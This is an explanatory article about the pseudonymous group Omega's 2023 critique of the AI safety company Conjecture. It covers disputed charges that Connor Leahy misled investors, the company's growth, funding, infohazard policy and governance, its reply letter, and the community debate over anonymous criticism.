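Omega's most serious charge was that Leahy told people whatever he expected them to find most compelling. The only specific example came from an unnamed, experienced safety researcher, who recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. It is unclear whether Leahy drew this contrast himself or whether the researcher or Omega added it. If Leahy did, he was close to admitting that he planned to mislead investors. If not, he may only have said that he would stress products to people who wanted a return.

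In the comments, Omega said it had several sources, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. It also narrowed the charge, claiming only that Leahy's pitch gave investors the impression of a company focused mainly on products, not that he had hidden his interest in alignment from them. Another commenter listed the honesty of the business plan first among their concerns and objected to selling investors one vision and effective altruists another. They had heard many bad reports about Conjecture but gave no further details on this point, so the comment may not be independent evidence.

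Marius Hobbhahn heard the opposite from current and former staff, who told him that Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce extreme risks from AI. Products were part of the plan to do this, and to the best of Hobbhahn's knowledge every investor knew what they were investing in. He added that ideology often matters a great deal to angel investors, who put in their own money, even though they also want a return.

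Rohin Shah replied that it was reasonable to assume investors wanted profit, and saw no strong reason to think Omega was the one who was wrong. He later called both positions reasonable. Omega asked how close Hobbhahn's sources had been to the negotiations, but Hobbhahn could not say. He admitted he did not know who was right, and mainly objected to how confident Omega was.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Leahy could have told investors about the safety aim and still spent most of a pitch on products. By mid-2023 about a third of the staff worked on products, by Omega's own estimate, so he could truthfully have told investors that products mattered and safety funders that research came first. Both audiences also had public information about the company. Conjecture's launch post had described it as an alignment organization. In an interview about the new company, which the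 host recommended to EA donors, Leahy discussed why it was for-profit and what its products might look like.

This makes outright concealment unlikely, but Leahy could still have given some people a misleading idea of his priorities, as Omega's sources believed. A pitch document or an on-the-record account from an investor could have helped settle the matter, but neither side published one.

### What makes someone an AI safety expert

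Omega had also heard that Conjecture presented its staff to governments as "experts with stature" in AI safety, "when in reality they are not". A LessWrong commenter, TurnTrout, asked what standard Omega was using. TurnTrout wrote that the sentence read like a statement of common knowledge but seemed to be a personal judgement.

Omega's answer largely confirmed this. It did not consider Conjecture as expert as the alignment leaders and researchers at organizations such as Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and CHAI, or the alignment teams at the large AI companies, mainly because it thought Conjecture's research was poor. Omega had also talked to many senior researchers and had the impression that they did not regard Conjecture as a top alignment organization. A handful of them had reviewed the draft and not disagreed.

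A CHAI researcher, whom Omega addressed as Erik, thought this was the wrong test. In his view, someone who advises governments needs to have thought about the problem in depth, talk sensibly about it, know where safety researchers disagree, and understand AI in general well. Judging mostly by talks and podcasts, he thought Leahy did fairly well. He could think of people with more expertise, but closer to 10 than 100. He also found it odd to rank expertise by employer, since some people at CHAI hardly thought about safety. He did not think anyone should defer to him over someone from Conjecture just because he worked at CHAI.

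Erik's test suits the purpose better because officials usually need someone who can explain a field and its disagreements, and a person can do that well without leading its research. Erik added that it would be bad if Conjecture presented controversial views as ones that safety researchers shared, but he did not know whether it did, and this did not seem to be Omega's complaint. Such a complaint would have been stronger, because it concerns what Conjecture told officials rather than the quality of its papers. Omega published no example of what anyone at Conjecture had said to a government.

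Omega had also heard that Conjecture's outreach was reducing policymakers' goodwill. One commenter asked whether these reports came from parliamentary aides or from random people on a chat server, and cited a recent government announcement as evidence that politicians were taking the subject seriously. The same commenter thought Leahy usually improved the news articles that quoted him. According to Wikipedia, Leahy took part in the first AI Safety Summit later in 2023 and has testified before Canada's House of Commons, though such invitations reflect his prominence and don't show that officials found him helpful.

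A former MIRI researcher, who had earlier recommended that FTX's foundation give Conjecture several million dollars, later made a more specific criticism of the outreach. He thought Conjecture's public campaigning had made good AI policy harder to achieve. In his view, it had used Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's frank remarks about extinction to attack the safety policies that AI companies were adopting, which would discourage other company leaders from being frank. Another reader replied that such leaders should state their beliefs whatever the consequences. The dispute was about tactics, and the former supporter did not say that Conjecture had misled him.

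### Omega's edits and the missing reply from Leahy

Omega softened its language about Leahy before publication, after Conjecture complained about the tone of the draft. It added that he was highly driven, had built a medium-sized organization in his early twenties, and had shown that he could change his mind about safety. It also stated more clearly that he had publicly admitted his mistakes with GPT-2, and revised a passage that had called his model releases "rash behavior". On 15 June, after publication, it added advice that readers talk to other people about the alleged misrepresentation and draw their own conclusions.

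Omega did not withdraw any of the four charges. When the commenter objected to the charge about releasing models, Omega said it would make its doubts about the infohazard policy more prominent. It told another reader that its opinion of Leahy might improve if he acknowledged his part in forming Stability AI, if it heard that he and Conjecture were describing themselves more accurately, or if he had a solid plan for balancing profit and safety.

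No comment on either forum can be identified as coming from Leahy or his co-founders, and the company's letter did not answer the charges one by one. A commenter who had known some of the founders since EleutherAI's early days did not find the criticism of Leahy's character convincing, but disclosed being his friend. Leahy had already given a fuller account of the GPT-2 matter in 2019 than Omega did. His own account would have helped readers most on the allegation about investors, since he knew what he had told the investors.

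## Conjecture's growth, investors and ownership

Conjecture relied on venture capitalists for most of its roughly $10 million in funding, whatever Leahy told them about its aims. It grew quickly before it had research results that impressed Omega. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega argued that the need for profit could lead Conjecture to train ever more powerful models. Conjecture had published no plan for what it would do if profit and safety conflicted, and its founders held most of the votes.

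### Growth before results

Conjecture grew from four employees to at least 22, mostly in 2022. According to the EA Forum's entry on the company, many early staff, like Leahy and Black, had come from EleutherAI. Leahy and Black started the company partly because they were frustrated with EleutherAI's loose structure. They had little experience of expanding a research organization, though Alfour had more relevant experience because his software firm had over 30 staff.

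Omega guessed that Conjecture's leaders were expanding because they thought their results were good for such a young group, and that more people would let them test more ideas and learn faster. Omega disagreed on both counts. Redwood had hired similarly inexperienced people and, in Omega's opinion, done better research. The usual advice to start-ups is to stay small until they have a product that customers clearly want, and Omega thought the equivalent for Conjecture was a promising research agenda. A larger team needs more management, and people start to defend their own projects, which makes it harder to change direction. Omega expected this to be worse in alignment research, where it is much harder to tell whether an idea is working than whether a product is selling.

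Omega recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction that other alignment researchers found exciting. Omega also suggested a few senior hires, smaller product and policy teams, and perhaps a smaller company overall. Hobbhahn objected that hiring decisions depend on details that outsiders usually can't judge.

The prediction about changing direction was only partly right. Conjecture's size did not stop it from replacing its whole research agenda in November 2022, when it had already done much of its hiring. But many of its interpretability researchers then left. Like Redwood, Conjecture had built up a team for work that it soon stopped prioritizing.

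Omega also thought that Conjecture's few experienced people were too busy to train the newcomers, and that the newcomers would learn more in a university group or on an applied machine learning team at a large technology company. When Hobbhahn asked several current and former employees, they expected Conjecture to be better preparation for a career in alignment than a Google team working on something else. People who chose to work at Conjecture were likely to say this, but they had seen its mentoring at first hand.

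Conjecture also influenced newcomers outside its own staff. In 2022 it ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers that, judging by its organizer's retrospective, did not achieve its goals. It was also the fiscal sponsor, or legal and financial home, of the London branches of two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. Omega expected these programmes to do more good than harm, but worried that people who wanted a place would hesitate to criticize Conjecture, and advised the programmes to find a more neutral sponsor. Redwood's management of the Constellation office had similarly given people who depended on the office a reason to stay on good terms with Redwood.

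### How profit might have led to stronger models

Conjecture's launch post had argued for being a company, and the collapse of FTX gave that argument some support. Redwood relied on donations and lost its FTX grant, whereas a company can approach many investors and may eventually earn its own income. But Conjecture was not fully protected, since Sam Bankman-Fried was one of its investors.

Omega replied that investors who supply money quickly also want impressive results, voting shares and often seats on the board. It feared the following sequence:

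1. Conjecture cannot raise enough from funders who care mainly about safety, so it turns to commercial investors, who want to see a route to profit before they invest again.
2. It builds products on its own language models. Leahy had said that he wanted "a reliable pipeline to build and test new product ideas".
3. One of the products succeeds, and a competitor copies it. The competitor's version is better because it runs on a stronger model, perhaps one rented from OpenAI.
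4. To keep up, Conjecture either trains a model as strong as its competitors', which adds to the race, or rents one from them, which helps to pay for theirs.

According to Omega, Conjecture tried to raise a large round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, largely failed, and turned more towards venture capital. Omega thought this shortage of money was the main reason hiring slowed in 2023.

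Omega cited Verbalize, the transcription tool Conjecture released in early 2023, as an example of a product that would be easy to copy. Omega found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though Omega knew of no detailed comparison. Otter, Fireflies and Gong already sold competing products. As far as Omega knew, Verbalize had not yet succeeded commercially, but it had been on sale for only a few months.

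The example supports the third step better than the fourth. A company that loses transcription customers does not need one of the world's most powerful language models to win them back. Omega's sequence also leaves out the possibility that the company runs out of money and closes, as many start-ups do. Omega did accept that Conjecture might find products that were hard to copy, or for which its own models were good enough. It asked the company to show its plans to investors and safety researchers. It also considered Conjecture a much smaller risk than Anthropic, which was larger, growing faster and selling more.

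Omega's main precedents were OpenAI and, less clearly, Anthropic. Both began with people who said they cared about safety, and Omega thought OpenAI, at least, had done far more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. This was a good reason to ask Conjecture for a plan. But both companies are well known because they grew so large, and safety companies that stayed small or failed are easy to overlook, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often a company like Conjecture joins the race to build powerful AI.

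In their letter to Omega, Conjecture's leaders blamed the race on the people running the leading companies, who they said were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. If so, investor pressure was less of a danger than Omega thought, but who controlled Conjecture mattered even more.

Omega advised effective altruist funders to give Conjecture no more money until it had better governance. If they followed this advice, the company would have become more dependent on commercial money. Omega added that it would not recommend funding Conjecture even without these concerns, because the company's research record was too weak. Conjecture therefore had little to gain from these funders by improving its governance alone.

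### Whether the investors cared about safety

Conjecture's backers included Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Omega believed that many of the investors had little interest in alignment. It cited Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source software, a view that seemed at odds with Conjecture's secrecy.

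Hobbhahn asked how Omega knew that the investors would not support a company that did mostly safety work. He said the investors he knew of, including some Omega had not listed, seemed fairly committed to safety for venture capitalists. Omega answered that it did not consider them unusually bad, but expected them to care most about profit.

At least one investor publicly gave safety as a reason for its interest. The investment firm Plural explains its partner Ian Hogarth's interest in Conjecture by calling alignment "a major unsolved challenge", and warns that a machine smarter than people might not share human preferences. Hogarth later chaired the British government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Plural's page about its own investment is partly advertising, but a firm interested only in transcription software would have little reason to describe Conjecture this way. The investors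 probably had different motives, and neither Omega's generalization nor Hobbhahn's fits all of them.

Conjecture's investors also had limited power over the company, whatever their motives. As Omega understood it, venture capitalists owned only about a third of Conjecture, so they could not order Leahy to train a larger model. They could refuse to invest again, but even an investor who cared about safety might do that if the company earned too little.

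### The infohazard policy and the chief executive's power

The founders' majority protected Conjecture from its investors, but it also made the company's conduct depend heavily on the founders. Omega thought the infohazard policy concentrated power further, in Leahy alone. The policy separated secret and private projects from work that Conjecture could publish. Staff saw only the projects they needed to know about, and might not know that others existed. Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator", with "access to all secrets and private projects", and Omega concluded that only he could see everything.

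Conjecture adopted the policy in its first few months. It separates projects to limit what any one employee can leak, because research meant to explain or control models can also help people build stronger ones. Conjecture published the policy hoping that other organizations would adopt something similar, but reported only verbal support. Omega compared the policy to practices at hedge funds and in classified research projects, and considered it stricter than necessary.

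Omega's main objection was that employees who cannot see their company's strategy cannot challenge it or tell whether the company is making AI more dangerous. It gave two examples of technology company staff who knew enough about their employer's work to hold it to account. Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American military AI project, after its employees protested. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was adding to the risk.

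Omega admitted it did not know how much Conjecture kept secret from its own staff in practice. The objection is still good, because Conjecture could have given full access to one or two people who did not report to Leahy, which would have reduced the problem without making anything public.

### Springing governance and the comparison with OpenAI

As a remedy, Omega proposed "springing governance", in which the founders run the company at first but lose their votes when it reaches a trigger set in advance, such as a certain valuation, a certain amount of investment, or signs that artificial general intelligence is close. The votes would then pass to an independent board of outside advisers, whom Conjecture could choose itself. The owners would keep their financial stakes, so a founder with 40% of the shares would still receive 40% of any dividend.

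A trigger based on how much money a company has raised would be easy for everyone to check, but funding is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Signs of very powerful AI are a better measure, but people would disagree about them, and Conjecture's secrecy policy might have meant that only Leahy saw them.

Omega called Conjecture's structure "notably worse" than OpenAI's, where a non-profit controlled a company that limited its investors' profits. Five months after the critique, on 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit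 corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and dropped the limit on profits. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but held about a quarter of the shares.

OpenAI had a formal check that Conjecture lacked, since nobody outside Conjecture's founding team could have dismissed Leahy. But the check was much weaker than it had looked in June 2023. A springing board might face the same problem, because it would take over just when the company had become valuable and its staff and investors had most to lose. The crisis also weakens Omega's argument about employees, because OpenAI's employees used their power to bring the chief executive back after five days. Omega considered OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world", so it cannot have thought that a better structure was enough to make a company behave well.

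Formal control of Conjecture later became more concentrated. Black resigned as a director in December 2023. By January 2026, Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page of company-register data, listed Leahy as the only director and the only person with significant control, which in Britain usually means having more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

### Conjecture after 2023

Conjecture stopped growing at about the time Omega criticized it for growing too fast. In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, a post of February 2024, Leahy described "a well oiled and professional company 20 strong". The figures from Endole show a company that was running short of money:

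| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 25 | 21 |
| Cash at the end of the year | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Assets minus liabilities | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |

Conjecture cannot have paid off £20.8 million of liabilities in cash, because it did not have that much. Most likely, investors had provided money in exchange for a right to shares later, and received the shares in 2024. If so, Conjecture had probably raised well over the $10 million that Omega knew of, since £21.1 million was then worth about $27 million. But companies sometimes revalue such rights, so the figure may be higher than the amount investors paid.

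Conjecture's cash fell by £4.8 million in 2024, so its products do not seem to have covered its costs. By the end of that year it was planning "Cognitive Software", a more ambitious business than transcription. At the 2024 rate of spending, its remaining cash would have lasted about seven months. The company kept going for longer, but in March 2026 Leahy announced that it was winding down. Lack of money was probably one reason.

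Another reason was probably that Conjecture's leaders had become more interested in stopping the race than in building a safer alternative. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year he worked with ControlAI to argue for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence. He, Alfour and three co-authors then wrote *The Compendium*, which publicly argues at length that the race could end in catastrophe. According to ControlAI's profile of him, Leahy has also briefed several governments, including the United States, Britain and Canada. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI* on its home page. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced a bill in the US Congress that would do so.

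The slide that Omega predicted does not appear to have happened. Conjecture could not afford to compete with the largest developers. Altman had put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, about ten times the cash that Conjecture held at the end of 2023. Leahy's 2024 post says that Conjecture had "built state of the art language models", which sounds like the fourth step, but these may have been models that were very good for their size or for a particular task. Conjecture's secrecy makes it impossible to rule out unpublished models.

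Omega correctly predicted that Conjecture would struggle to support itself with products, but the company then closed rather than joining the race as Omega had expected. Leahy's campaign to ban superintelligence makes it less likely that he ever wanted to build it. Still, Conjecture never had to choose between its safety aims and an offer of hundreds of millions of dollars for a larger model, so its history is weak evidence about whether founder control would have kept it out of the race.

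## Conjecture's letter of reply and the argument over anonymous criticism

After reading a draft of the critique, Conjecture's leaders sent Omega a letter signed by the company's "C-Suite", without individual names. Omega printed it in an appendix to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, followed by its own answers. Most of the letter is about how Omega conducted the critique, and little of it addresses whether the claims were true.

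### The letter and Omega's answers

The leaders called the draft a hit piece, "whether intentional or not", and said this made it pointless to respond line by line. They complained that Omega had obscured the details of private conversations, had written nothing positive about Leahy, and had treated his publicly admitted mistakes as examples of "low-integrity" behaviour. Omega softened the passages about Leahy before publishing, and the phrase "low-integrity" does not appear in the final text. The leaders were therefore responding to a version that outsiders have never seen, and their letter may look excessive today partly because Omega acted on it.

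Conjecture also said that the draft contained inaccuracies, but did not list them. Readers could easily have checked a short list, and it would have given them a reason to doubt the rest of the critique. For example, the published version still dates the release of Leahy's early code about a month too late. Conjecture had a better excuse for not discussing the alleged misrepresentation, since Omega acknowledged that its promises of confidentiality made this charge difficult to answer.

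The most serious accusation in the letter was that most of the critique came from a confidential discussion. In August 2022 Conjecture had shared plans and documents with the team at FTX's foundation and about 15 "regrantors", people given foundation money to grant to others. Part of the discussion took place on Slack, a workplace chat service. Conjecture concluded that either somebody had leaked the material to Omega or one of Omega's authors had taken part, and that either would breach confidentiality. Its leaders considered the discussion a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had gone through. They were sad that their openness in it had led people in the Bay Area to regard them as secretive.

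Omega denied the accusation. It said that over 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions, which it had formed by talking to Conjecture and to other people in the field. It identified three passages that Conjecture might have had in mind:

| Passage in the draft | What Omega did |
|---|---|
| A conversation about Conjecture's original research priorities | Removed it |
| Figures for Conjecture's growth plans | Removed the figures |
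| How Conjecture and Leahy presented themselves to others | Kept it, and said the information came from elsewhere |

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines published documents with impressions from private conversations. Omega also did not say how it obtained the material it removed, or whether any of its authors had been in the channel. Its only explicit denial of using the channel concerned the passage it kept, which suggests that some of the removed material came from there.

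Still, Conjecture seems to exaggerate when it says "most". Omega's sections on GPT-2, EleutherAI and Conjecture's research rely mainly on public sources. People in the Bay Area also had other chances to form an opinion of the company. Its team spent a month there in 2022, when three or four staff regularly worked at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace. It also hosted a party for a couple of hundred people, mostly safety researchers.

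Conjecture said it would be happy to publish the whole Slack discussion if the other participants agreed, and Omega encouraged Conjecture to share its past plans. The transcript would have shown how much Omega had taken from it and how Conjecture had described its priorities to one group of possible funders, but not what Leahy told commercial investors.

Conjecture's complaint that Omega had attacked outdated strategies was partly justified, since most of the research Omega discussed predated the change to cognitive emulation. Omega answered that there was little public information about the new direction, and that an organization's record is one of the best predictors of its future impact. Conjecture could not reasonably keep its current plan secret and also object when critics focused on what it had published.

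Conjecture's leaders also suspected that Omega had turned a disagreement about strategy into an attack on their reputation. They had criticized effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and worried that the Alignment Research Center's tests for dangerous abilities had made the model look safer than it was. They guessed that the friction this caused had led to Omega's concern about "unilateral action", which meant approaching politicians and the media in ways that could make it harder for other safety groups to build relationships with them.

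Omega replied that it and many other effective altruists shared some of these worries, but that the worries had played no part in its critique. It objected instead that Conjecture's outreach risked being alarmist and could make warnings about extreme risks less credible. But whether outreach is alarmist depends on how dangerous the situation is and what people should do about it, so the disagreement about strategy was harder to leave out of the critique than Omega suggested.

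Commenters took up this point. One asked whether raising the alarm might be the right response to an alarming situation. Another mentioned the unilateralist's curse, in which any of several groups can act alone and the one that most overestimates the benefits is likely to do so, even if the others rightly think the action harmful. The first commenter replied that effective altruists had themselves provided the worst examples of this by supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A third cited Linus Pauling, the American chemist who sued the Eisenhower administration over fallout from nuclear tests and joined protests outside the White House. According to this commenter, Pauling's extreme demands made moderate disarmament proposals look more reasonable.

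The votes may also reflect a cultural divide between the two forums. At one point the critique had a net score of 113 from 80 votes on the EA Forum, but 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. Some readers thought LessWrong users felt closer to Conjecture, which expected powerful AI soon and was pessimistic about the outcome. But the Redwood critique had also done much better on the EA Forum, scoring 338 there and 1 on LessWrong, so LessWrong users may have been less receptive to this kind of post. That comparison is weak too, because Omega posted the Redwood critique on LessWrong several weeks late and only 12 people voted there.

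Finally, the leaders argued that Omega was blaming the wrong people for the race to build powerful AI. They wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should campaign for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. They cited Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. They also noted that no leader of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

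Omega agreed that these companies were concerning but said this did not erase its concerns about Conjecture. That answer is sufficient on Conjecture's research and honesty, but less convincing as a defence of Omega's career advice, which ranked the alignment teams at those three companies above Conjecture. Someone who believes that any work for a leading developer helps it race would reverse that ranking, and Omega did not explain why they would be wrong.

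### What a debate or a questionnaire could have settled

Conjecture asked Omega to rewrite the critique as questions and answers, or at least to make it more balanced. It repeated a standing offer to debate anyone, and said it would be glad to help create a questionnaire for all AI organizations about their plans. The company had run a series of public debates, including one between its co-founder Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano. It had sometimes declined private debates with people who did not want their views on the record, and thought this might have contributed to its reputation for not engaging with criticism.

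Omega said this was not what it had meant, and that it knew several people who had found it very hard to give Conjecture feedback privately. According to Omega, these people found that staff sometimes missed the point or became defensive, and that some often implied the critic had ulterior motives. Omega said the company's leaders would offer many counterarguments, none of them strong, and compared this to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which a speaker makes more points than an opponent has time to rebut.

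Readers who had dealt with Conjecture were divided. One had written several posts that drew on or disagreed with its research, and had not found its researchers defensive the few times they responded. Another had doubted Omega's description until they read a LessWrong response from janus, who wrote "Simulators" under that pseudonym and had worked at Conjecture. This reader found the company's letter rather defensive too, but acknowledged that cultural differences might be the cause.

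Omega turned down the debate because it did not have time. A debate might have clarified whether cognitive emulation was feasible, but it would also have rewarded producing arguments quickly, the habit Omega had complained about. The questionnaire was the better idea because readers could have compared answers from Conjecture, Redwood and the large AI companies about who controlled them, what they kept secret and how they would choose between safety and income. Conjecture could also have answered these questions without waiting for the others.

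Neither format would have resolved the charge that Leahy misled investors and officials. That depended on witnesses whom Omega had promised not to name.

### Omega's advice to job seekers, funders and the community

The advice about jobs caused the most argument. Omega suggested Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI as alternatives to Conjecture, along with several academic groups and the alignment teams at the large AI companies. A reader whom Omega addressed as Bruce doubted that these places could take many more people, and had heard that mentoring was scarce throughout AI safety. Bruce asked what someone should do if their only options were a job at Conjecture and independent research on a grant.

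Omega thought few people would be in that position, because many organizations competed for the same small group of candidates. But it revised its advice to say that someone might do well at Conjecture if they were excited by cognitive emulation, could work with little mentoring, and were confident they could resist any pressure to make AI more powerful. It was "somewhat ambivalent" about whether Conjecture was better than independent research.

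People who knew the company more directly gave conflicting reports. One commenter had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, and none were positive. The commenter understood that Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and that most of the team had then left. Conjecture had also abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to Britain for it. A current employee replied that they enjoyed working there, as did all six colleagues they had asked. A recent employee also recommended the company, especially to people in Europe.

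Neither set of reports is a fair sample. Employees may hesitate to tell a colleague that they are unhappy, and those who disliked the company most had probably left. Bad experiences make better stories, and people tend to repeat them more widely. The cancelled workshop is the most useful detail because many people outside Conjecture could have confirmed or denied it.

Omega's advice would have required little change from funders. Omega wrote that Conjecture had largely failed to raise money from prominent EA funders and that, where it succeeded, it had received much less than it first asked for.

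The advice about Conjecture's standing in the community went further. Omega listed ways people implicitly endorsed the company, such as giving it a table at career fairs, hosting its events, letting it sponsor training programmes and recommending it to friends. Omega said it did not want anyone to shun Conjecture and that people should still read research they found worthwhile, but if organizers had withdrawn everything on the list, they would have come close to shunning it. One commenter thought the evidence fell far short of justifying this.

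### Whether a warning needs more evidence than a recommendation

Marius Hobbhahn, who had defended Conjecture's approach to research, argued that telling alignment researchers not to join it required "an extremely high bar of evidence". Omega had presented itself as an experienced member of the field, so readers would take its advice seriously, and a newcomer might not apply. Hobbhahn thought the evidence did not justify that. He had privately advised people against particular organizations, but always with each person's circumstances in mind. He thought a public warning needed more evidence because it reached far more people, who knew less about the background.

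Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed. He had given people similar warnings on less evidence than Omega had collected. He also pointed out that nobody asks for much evidence when someone publicly recommends an employer. If a person had written that Conjecture was "a great place doing great work", without any details, he doubted that anyone would have accused them of using their power irresponsibly. In comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, he considered three reasons for treating recommendations and warnings differently:

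- People rarely start things, so it should be easy for new organizations to get going. This is a reason to be more lenient towards recommendations.
- An organization has strong incentives to recommend itself, but people who warn against it usually gain nothing and may suffer for it. The organization will also point out mistakes in a warning, while mistakes in a recommendation tend to go uncorrected. This is a reason to be more lenient towards warnings.
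- Recommendations can make people excited about the community's work, which motivates them. Warnings do not have this benefit.

Shah thought the incentives mattered most. He would have preferred people to demand more evidence for recommendations, but if he could change only the standard for warnings, he would lower it almost to zero, certainly well below the level Omega had met.

Hobbhahn accepted the main point, that warnings should not need more evidence than recommendations. His opinion of Omega's advice went from "this was unjustified" to "they should have used different wording". He still wanted both kinds of advice to say whom they applied to. He also felt that a warning after a long investigation sounds more severe than a passing remark, though he conceded that this affects the warning's impact more than its content. He posted both his original objection and his change of mind on LessWrong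 as well. Omega's revised advice to generally prefer other organizations was close to the wording he had suggested.

Shah's argument is persuasive for career advice, an overall judgement that readers can weigh against other people's. It is less persuasive for the accusation that Leahy misrepresented his company, a factual claim about a named person. Shah argues partly that an organization can correct false criticism. Conjecture could have corrected false statements about its research, but it could not easily correct an account of a conversation that Omega refused to identify. A warning needs more support from other sources when it relies more on such accounts.

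### The case against anonymity and the case for it

Readers did not know who Omega's sources were or who was vouching for them. An anonymous EA Forum user objected to this in a post calling the critiques hit pieces. The user asked Omega to immediately disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and asked the community to agree on principles for anonymous criticism. They argued that accused people have a right to face their accuser, and that anonymous attacks on an organization's research, character and funding are easy to abuse. They quoted Omega's warning on this point from the Redwood instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, and asked what Omega's authors stood to gain.

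This question was reasonable because some of Omega's advice would also have benefited a rival of Conjecture. Omega had told the company to stop hiring junior staff, funders to withhold money, and job candidates to look elsewhere.

Readers downvoted the post to a score of −25. A commenter noted that its writer had apparently created a throwaway account to criticize a pseudonymous one. The commenter wrote that if people were afraid to do even that under their usual names, Omega's use of a pseudonym looked justified. The writer replied that there was no inconsistency, because they had relied on known facts while Omega had made accusations that nobody could verify. They also offered to have their identity checked if the community set up a procedure.

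JWS, a forum user who thought Omega was acting in good faith, objected more narrowly that its members could not use any trust they had earned in the field to support ambiguous claims while they remained anonymous. For example, JWS had almost no way to judge whether Conjecture had annoyed British politicians, because the writers, the sources and the politicians were all unnamed. Omega said it found this frustrating too, but it believed its sources had high integrity and did not think it should stay silent just because a claim depended on trust. It urged people considering a job or collaboration with Conjecture to ask people they themselves trusted.

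Omega also disclosed in its July 2023 introduction to the series that its authors were sometimes the primary source for a claim but often could not say so, because doing so might identify them. Readers therefore cannot always tell whether Omega is passing on someone else's account or reporting what one of its authors saw.

Omega defended anonymity mainly by citing professional risk and its belief that much criticism of AI safety organizations never reached the people who most needed it. The discussion gave some evidence of this. The commenter who had heard only bad stories about Conjecture had considered writing a critical post and knew someone else who felt similarly. Oliver Habryka, who had reviewed Redwood's injury project and had substantial concerns about Conjecture, had also considered writing one. None of them had published a full critique before Omega did.

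A later dispute suggests why people might keep quiet. Two former employees of Nonlinear, another EA organization, had made allegations against it under the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. One forum user, who thought the allegations were false, wrote that anyone running an EA organization would want to know the accusers' names to avoid hiring them. He was objecting to dishonest accusers, but an employer who didn't believe an honest accuser could treat them the same way.

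The risk seems smaller for criticism of research. Jacob Steinhardt used his own name to criticize Redwood's execution and Open Philanthropy's choice of grants, although he had advised Redwood and received money from Open Philanthropy. As a professor he was safer than most, but Shah, Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda also openly discussed the quality of each organization's work. Anonymity was more valuable for the complaints about managers and the allegations about Leahy, which readers also found hardest to check.

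The main writer for Omega found that anonymity also made it easier to concentrate on whether the criticisms were true, because they felt less attached to the criticisms when their reputation was not at stake. They were proud of their work, though, and regretted that nobody would recognize it.

*The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, another post in the wider argument, accepted that people who hide their names may be judging the risks correctly. It argued that if they are, the community should fix the conditions that make it dangerous to speak. It also described some anonymous comments as cowardice.

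The EA Forum's moderators had a simpler precaution for individual accusations. They used a standard notice asking readers to wait for corroboration, which one of them had added to the former Redwood employee's comment. This lets people speak while discouraging readers from believing them too quickly, but somebody still has to look for the corroboration.

The throwaway account's most useful suggestion was that a small panel of trusted people from different organizations examine the credentials, funding and biases of anonymous critics. The panel could also have confirmed that Omega's sources were separate people with first-hand knowledge, without naming them. Omega described no such check when it later explained its methods.

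### How Omega handled drafts, corrections and hostility

Omega showed both organizations a draft before publishing, and even readers who disliked the critiques gave it credit for this. JWS called it "a very good sign". Sharing drafts led to improvements, since Conjecture's letter prompted Omega to remove possibly confidential material and describe Leahy more fairly. It also gave Conjecture's leaders a prominent place to reply, though Omega was sad that they had not engaged more.

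Omega also recorded its edits more carefully than most forum writers do. In the Conjecture critique, it dated them in footnotes and marked those that affected its opinions or recommendations. Readers prompted many of these edits, and some were important, such as the correction about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. But corrections depended on Omega acting on what readers told it, and it never removed a claim about superintelligent characters that a commenter could not find in "Simulators".

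Readers also corrected Omega's opponents. Hobbhahn first wrote that people who lacked context were thanking Omega for "all the insights". Another commenter, Linch, searched the page and found the phrase only in Hobbhahn's own comment. Hobbhahn explained that he had misread Linch's praise of Omega's process as praise of its conclusions, and changed his comment.

Some readers objected to Omega's focus on criticism. One asked why it wrote critiques and not balanced evaluations, and said that a group set up to find fault made the movement feel hostile. Omega answered that it did consider merits, but that organizations already publicized those themselves. A reader whom Omega addressed as Pablo wanted each post to reflect Omega's actual opinion of the organization, without being made more negative to offset other people's publicity. Omega denied doing this, and said it would assess the next organizations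 on its list more favorably. The denial is difficult to reconcile with its explanation for focusing on faults.

The group also had few resources for what it attempted. It reported spending about 50 hours on the Redwood critique, a little over one full-time working week for one person. Omega said that with more time it would have shown the final version to reviewers outside Redwood, who might have noticed gaps such as the missing step Nuño Sempere found in its argument about money. The Conjecture critique took many weekends, and its authors then spent several hours answering comments in the first week.

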